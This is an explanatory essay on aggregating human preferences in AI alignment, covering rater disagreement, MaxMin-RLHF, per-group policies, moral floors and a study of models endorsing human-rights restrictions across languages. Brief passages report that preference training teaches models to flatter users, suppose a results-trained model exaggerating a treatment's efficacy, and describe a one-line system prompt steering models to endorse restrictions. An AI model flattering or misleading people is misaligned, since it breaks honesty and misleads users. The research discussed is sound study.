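Missing information is harder to fix by changing the rule for combining preferences. One comparison per person doesn't record how strongly people feel, so a 50–50 result could mean either indifference or intense disagreement. A developer who wants to protect the worst-served group needs to know which it is. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish them, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, and asking each rater a second question is a fairly cheap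 way to improve the data.

### What happens when raters disagree

Many developers take a majority vote among raters before training and discard the minority's ratings as noise. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested the effects of this practice in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85 per cent of cases.

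The researchers then used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in five ways. GPT-4o mini scored the models' answers for toxicity before and after training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's, picked at random | −0.146 |
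| Only unanimous ones | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that suppressing minority perspectives weakens alignment.

The table supports a narrower conclusion, that a seemingly technical choice about how to combine ratings can noticeably change a model. Averaging also removes disagreement, yet it did about as well as keeping every rating, perhaps because averages preserve how strongly people felt, which a majority vote can lose. The amount of data matters too, since raters agreed unanimously on only about 15 per cent of the answers. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the models treated minorities more fairly, because nobody asked people in the minority whether the resulting models served them better.

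Keeping all the toxicity ratings instead of taking a majority vote made a difference of 0.084, which was larger than the differences from changing whose ratings the researchers used. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046.

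### Protecting the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to build the worst-served rule into training. It proves that a single reward model must serve some groups badly. Under the paper's assumptions, a group's minimum shortfall grows as its preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters shrinks.

One method sorts raters into clusters by their choices and fits a reward model to each cluster. At every training step, it finds the cluster the language model currently serves worst and adjusts the model's weights to serve that cluster better.

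In the larger of two experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with contrasting preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70 per cent of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, the model's accuracy for the second group fell to 42 per cent, worse than guessing. The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's. Across three pairs of groups, GPT-4 preferred the MaxMin-trained model's answers 56 to 60 per cent of the time when it applied the smaller group's standards, compared with 45 to 46 per cent after ordinary training on the ten-to-one data. MaxMin training did not lower the rate under the larger group's standards.

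The experiments may have made it unusually easy to protect the minority without making the majority worse off. In the smaller one, which used GPT-2, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both. But a reply to the grieving user can't both mention God and leave God out. The raters were also simulated and split cleanly into two groups, which real populations seldom do.

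In *APPA*, a later paper, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to predict how countries and demographic groups answer survey questions. Averaging the groups' rewards left the worst-served group with a poor match, while the worst-served rule, which considers only that group's reward, lowered the overall match. Their alternative gives every group some weight, but more to those the model has served badly so far. For example, a group with an average score of 0.5 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.6. Their method improved the match for the worst-served group by up to 28 per cent over averaging, and usually kept the overall match above that of the worst-served rule.

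The rule can even fail the group it is meant to protect. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports one comparison in which the rule made the groups' scores almost equal but left the lowest at about 0.28, compared with 0.31 under an adaptive rule. Training on one group's reward at a time discards what the model could have learned from the others, including preferences that all the groups share.

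### Serving each group separately

If groups want incompatible replies, the obvious answer is to give them different ones. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a party that can't agree on a restaurant and splits up for dinner. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that pooling preferences is procedurally unfair, whatever the model writes, because it gives common preferences more influence over training. In a controlled test, learning rewards separately narrowed the gaps between groups.

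Separate models become impractical when people belong to several groups at once, because 20 overlapping groups allow about a million combinations. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method for training one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. With enough data, no fixed reply or mix of replies would beat the policy by much in head-to-head votes within any group.

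They tested the new method on people's ratings of four coffees. With ordinary pooling by maximal lottery, the worst-served group would have got 28 per cent more value from its best fixed choice than it got from the lottery. With the new method, the figure was 8 per cent. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing a condolence message, and the method requires someone to list the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to.

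In practice a chatbot often has to guess which reply a user wants, and a wrong guess serves the user badly. Suppose a model sends the religious reply to everyone from a country where 60 per cent of people would want it. Using the values in the first table, the average is 0.64, the same as for the balanced reply. But four users in ten get a reply worth 0.1 to them instead of 0.7 because of where they come from. A guess based on nationality has to be right well over 60 per cent of the time to be worth making, even if stereotyping itself does no harm.

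Someone's demographic group is also only a limited guide to their values. Ali and colleagues measured how much people within each group agreed about toxicity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and found values from 0.33 to 0.44. A model trained on "Black participants' values" or "conservatives' values" would therefore still favor some members' views over others'.

A model could avoid guessing by asking the user, but few bereaved people want to answer questions first. It could instead send a balanced reply and then follow the user's lead, so that only the first reply would suit each group slightly less well. Halpern and colleagues worry more generally that personalisation narrows what people read and reinforces what they already think. That matters less for condolences than for a question about immigration.

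### Whether some values should be off limits

The methods so far count every preference, regardless of its content. Some people think this is right, and that a model should defer to the population it serves. Conitzer and colleagues mention that each country could build a system from its own citizens' feedback, and they expect wider participation to make people more willing to accept the result. A technology company also has no obvious mandate to correct another country's views on family life.

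Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that advocates of deference overlook what majorities believe. They cite estimates that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide, and most adults in some countries, think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Consensual same-sex activity is a crime in 67 countries. A model that deferred to the majority in one of these countries could tell a gay teenager asking for help that something is wrong with them.

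Defenders of deference can argue that the model should defer to the teenager, who is the one asking. This argument is good when a reply mainly affects the user, but it fails when a parent asks how to punish a child, because the child has no part in the conversation. Serving each group separately has the same problem, because it counts only users' preferences. Conitzer and colleagues define the relevant population as everyone an AI system affects, and note that small children may need someone to represent them.

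Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed minimum standard. A model should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that, they would let it adapt its language, its manners, and its advice on matters where neither side is plainly correct, such as how much adult children owe their parents. OpenAI's limits on localisation set a similar minimum standard, but with different requirements.

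Critics could object that any such floor is itself Western. Kazeev and Phan concede that their choice comes from a tradition, but reply that each item can be checked against something other than opinion, accuracy against reality and competence against results. They add that the floor constrains rich countries too. In one survey they cite, 68 per cent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services.

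The reply works fairly well for accuracy but less well for the cases that make people want a floor. Kazeev and Phan say that views on gender roles have no outside benchmark, so their own test would seem to let many of those views vary locally. They also say that models should never endorse caste segregation, but it's hard to see which of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness rules that out. Competence does cover physical punishment of children, because there is evidence that it harms them. But a floor that protects equality between people seems to need a moral commitment as well, and the complaint about the floor's origins would apply to that commitment too.

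Kazeev and Phan also propose training models towards what people aspire to instead of what they choose in the moment. People say they want honest chatbots but tend to reward ones that agree with them, so training on their choices teaches models to flatter. Where possible, Kazeev and Phan would judge advice by its results, such as whether a business plan produced a working business.

The danger is paternalism, since a developer can claim that users would want almost anything on reflection. Kazeev and Phan partly anticipate this, pointing out that a model trained only on results might learn to exaggerate how well a treatment works, because confident patients are more likely to keep taking it. They therefore treat honesty as a limit that no good result can override. That rules out lying to people for their own good, but it doesn't settle which results are good. A devout person and a secular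 one could each reflect for years on how to mourn and end up disagreeing more firmly.

### Human rights as a floor

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a natural candidate for a minimum moral standard, because the United Nations adopted it as a standard for all countries. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested how models treat it. They wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts one of 24 rights, sometimes during civil unrest or a natural disaster, and translated them into seven other languages with Google Translate. Eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, commented on each restriction. GPT-4.1 then rated the comments from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse).

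Most models endorsed restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The old GPT-3.5 was the extreme case, averaging 2.8 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on political and civil ones, such as a fair trial. They also accepted restrictions more readily after a natural disaster than during unrest.

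A high score is not necessarily a failure, since the declaration's rights can conflict and governments have to balance them. But the balance shouldn't depend on the language of the question. The shift is also poor evidence that the models respect local values, because the study didn't survey Chinese or Hindi speakers. Its only human comparison involved four people and 20 scenarios, and most of the models endorsed restrictions more than those four people did.

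System prompts moved the models further. Samway and colleagues told them to be a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, average scores under the two prompts differed by 3.1 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.3 with no system prompt, among the lowest scores in the study, and close to 5 when told to defend authority. Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 2.4 with the same instruction. A model can therefore seem to respect human rights by default but stop doing so when given a one-sentence instruction. A developer who wants a minimum level of support for rights has to test the model under hostile prompts and in every language it serves.

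A model with this kind of resistance could be less useful for cultural adaptation if it also ignored legitimate instructions about its users' values. The study didn't test for that.

The declaration is also open to the charge of being Western, since the United Nations adopted it in 1948, when much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. Samway and colleagues found broadly similar patterns with scenarios based on the European Convention on Human Rights, but using another European document does little to answer that charge. They suggest repeating the test with the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration. Limits that appear in all of these documents would be easier to defend as a common minimum than limits taken from only one.
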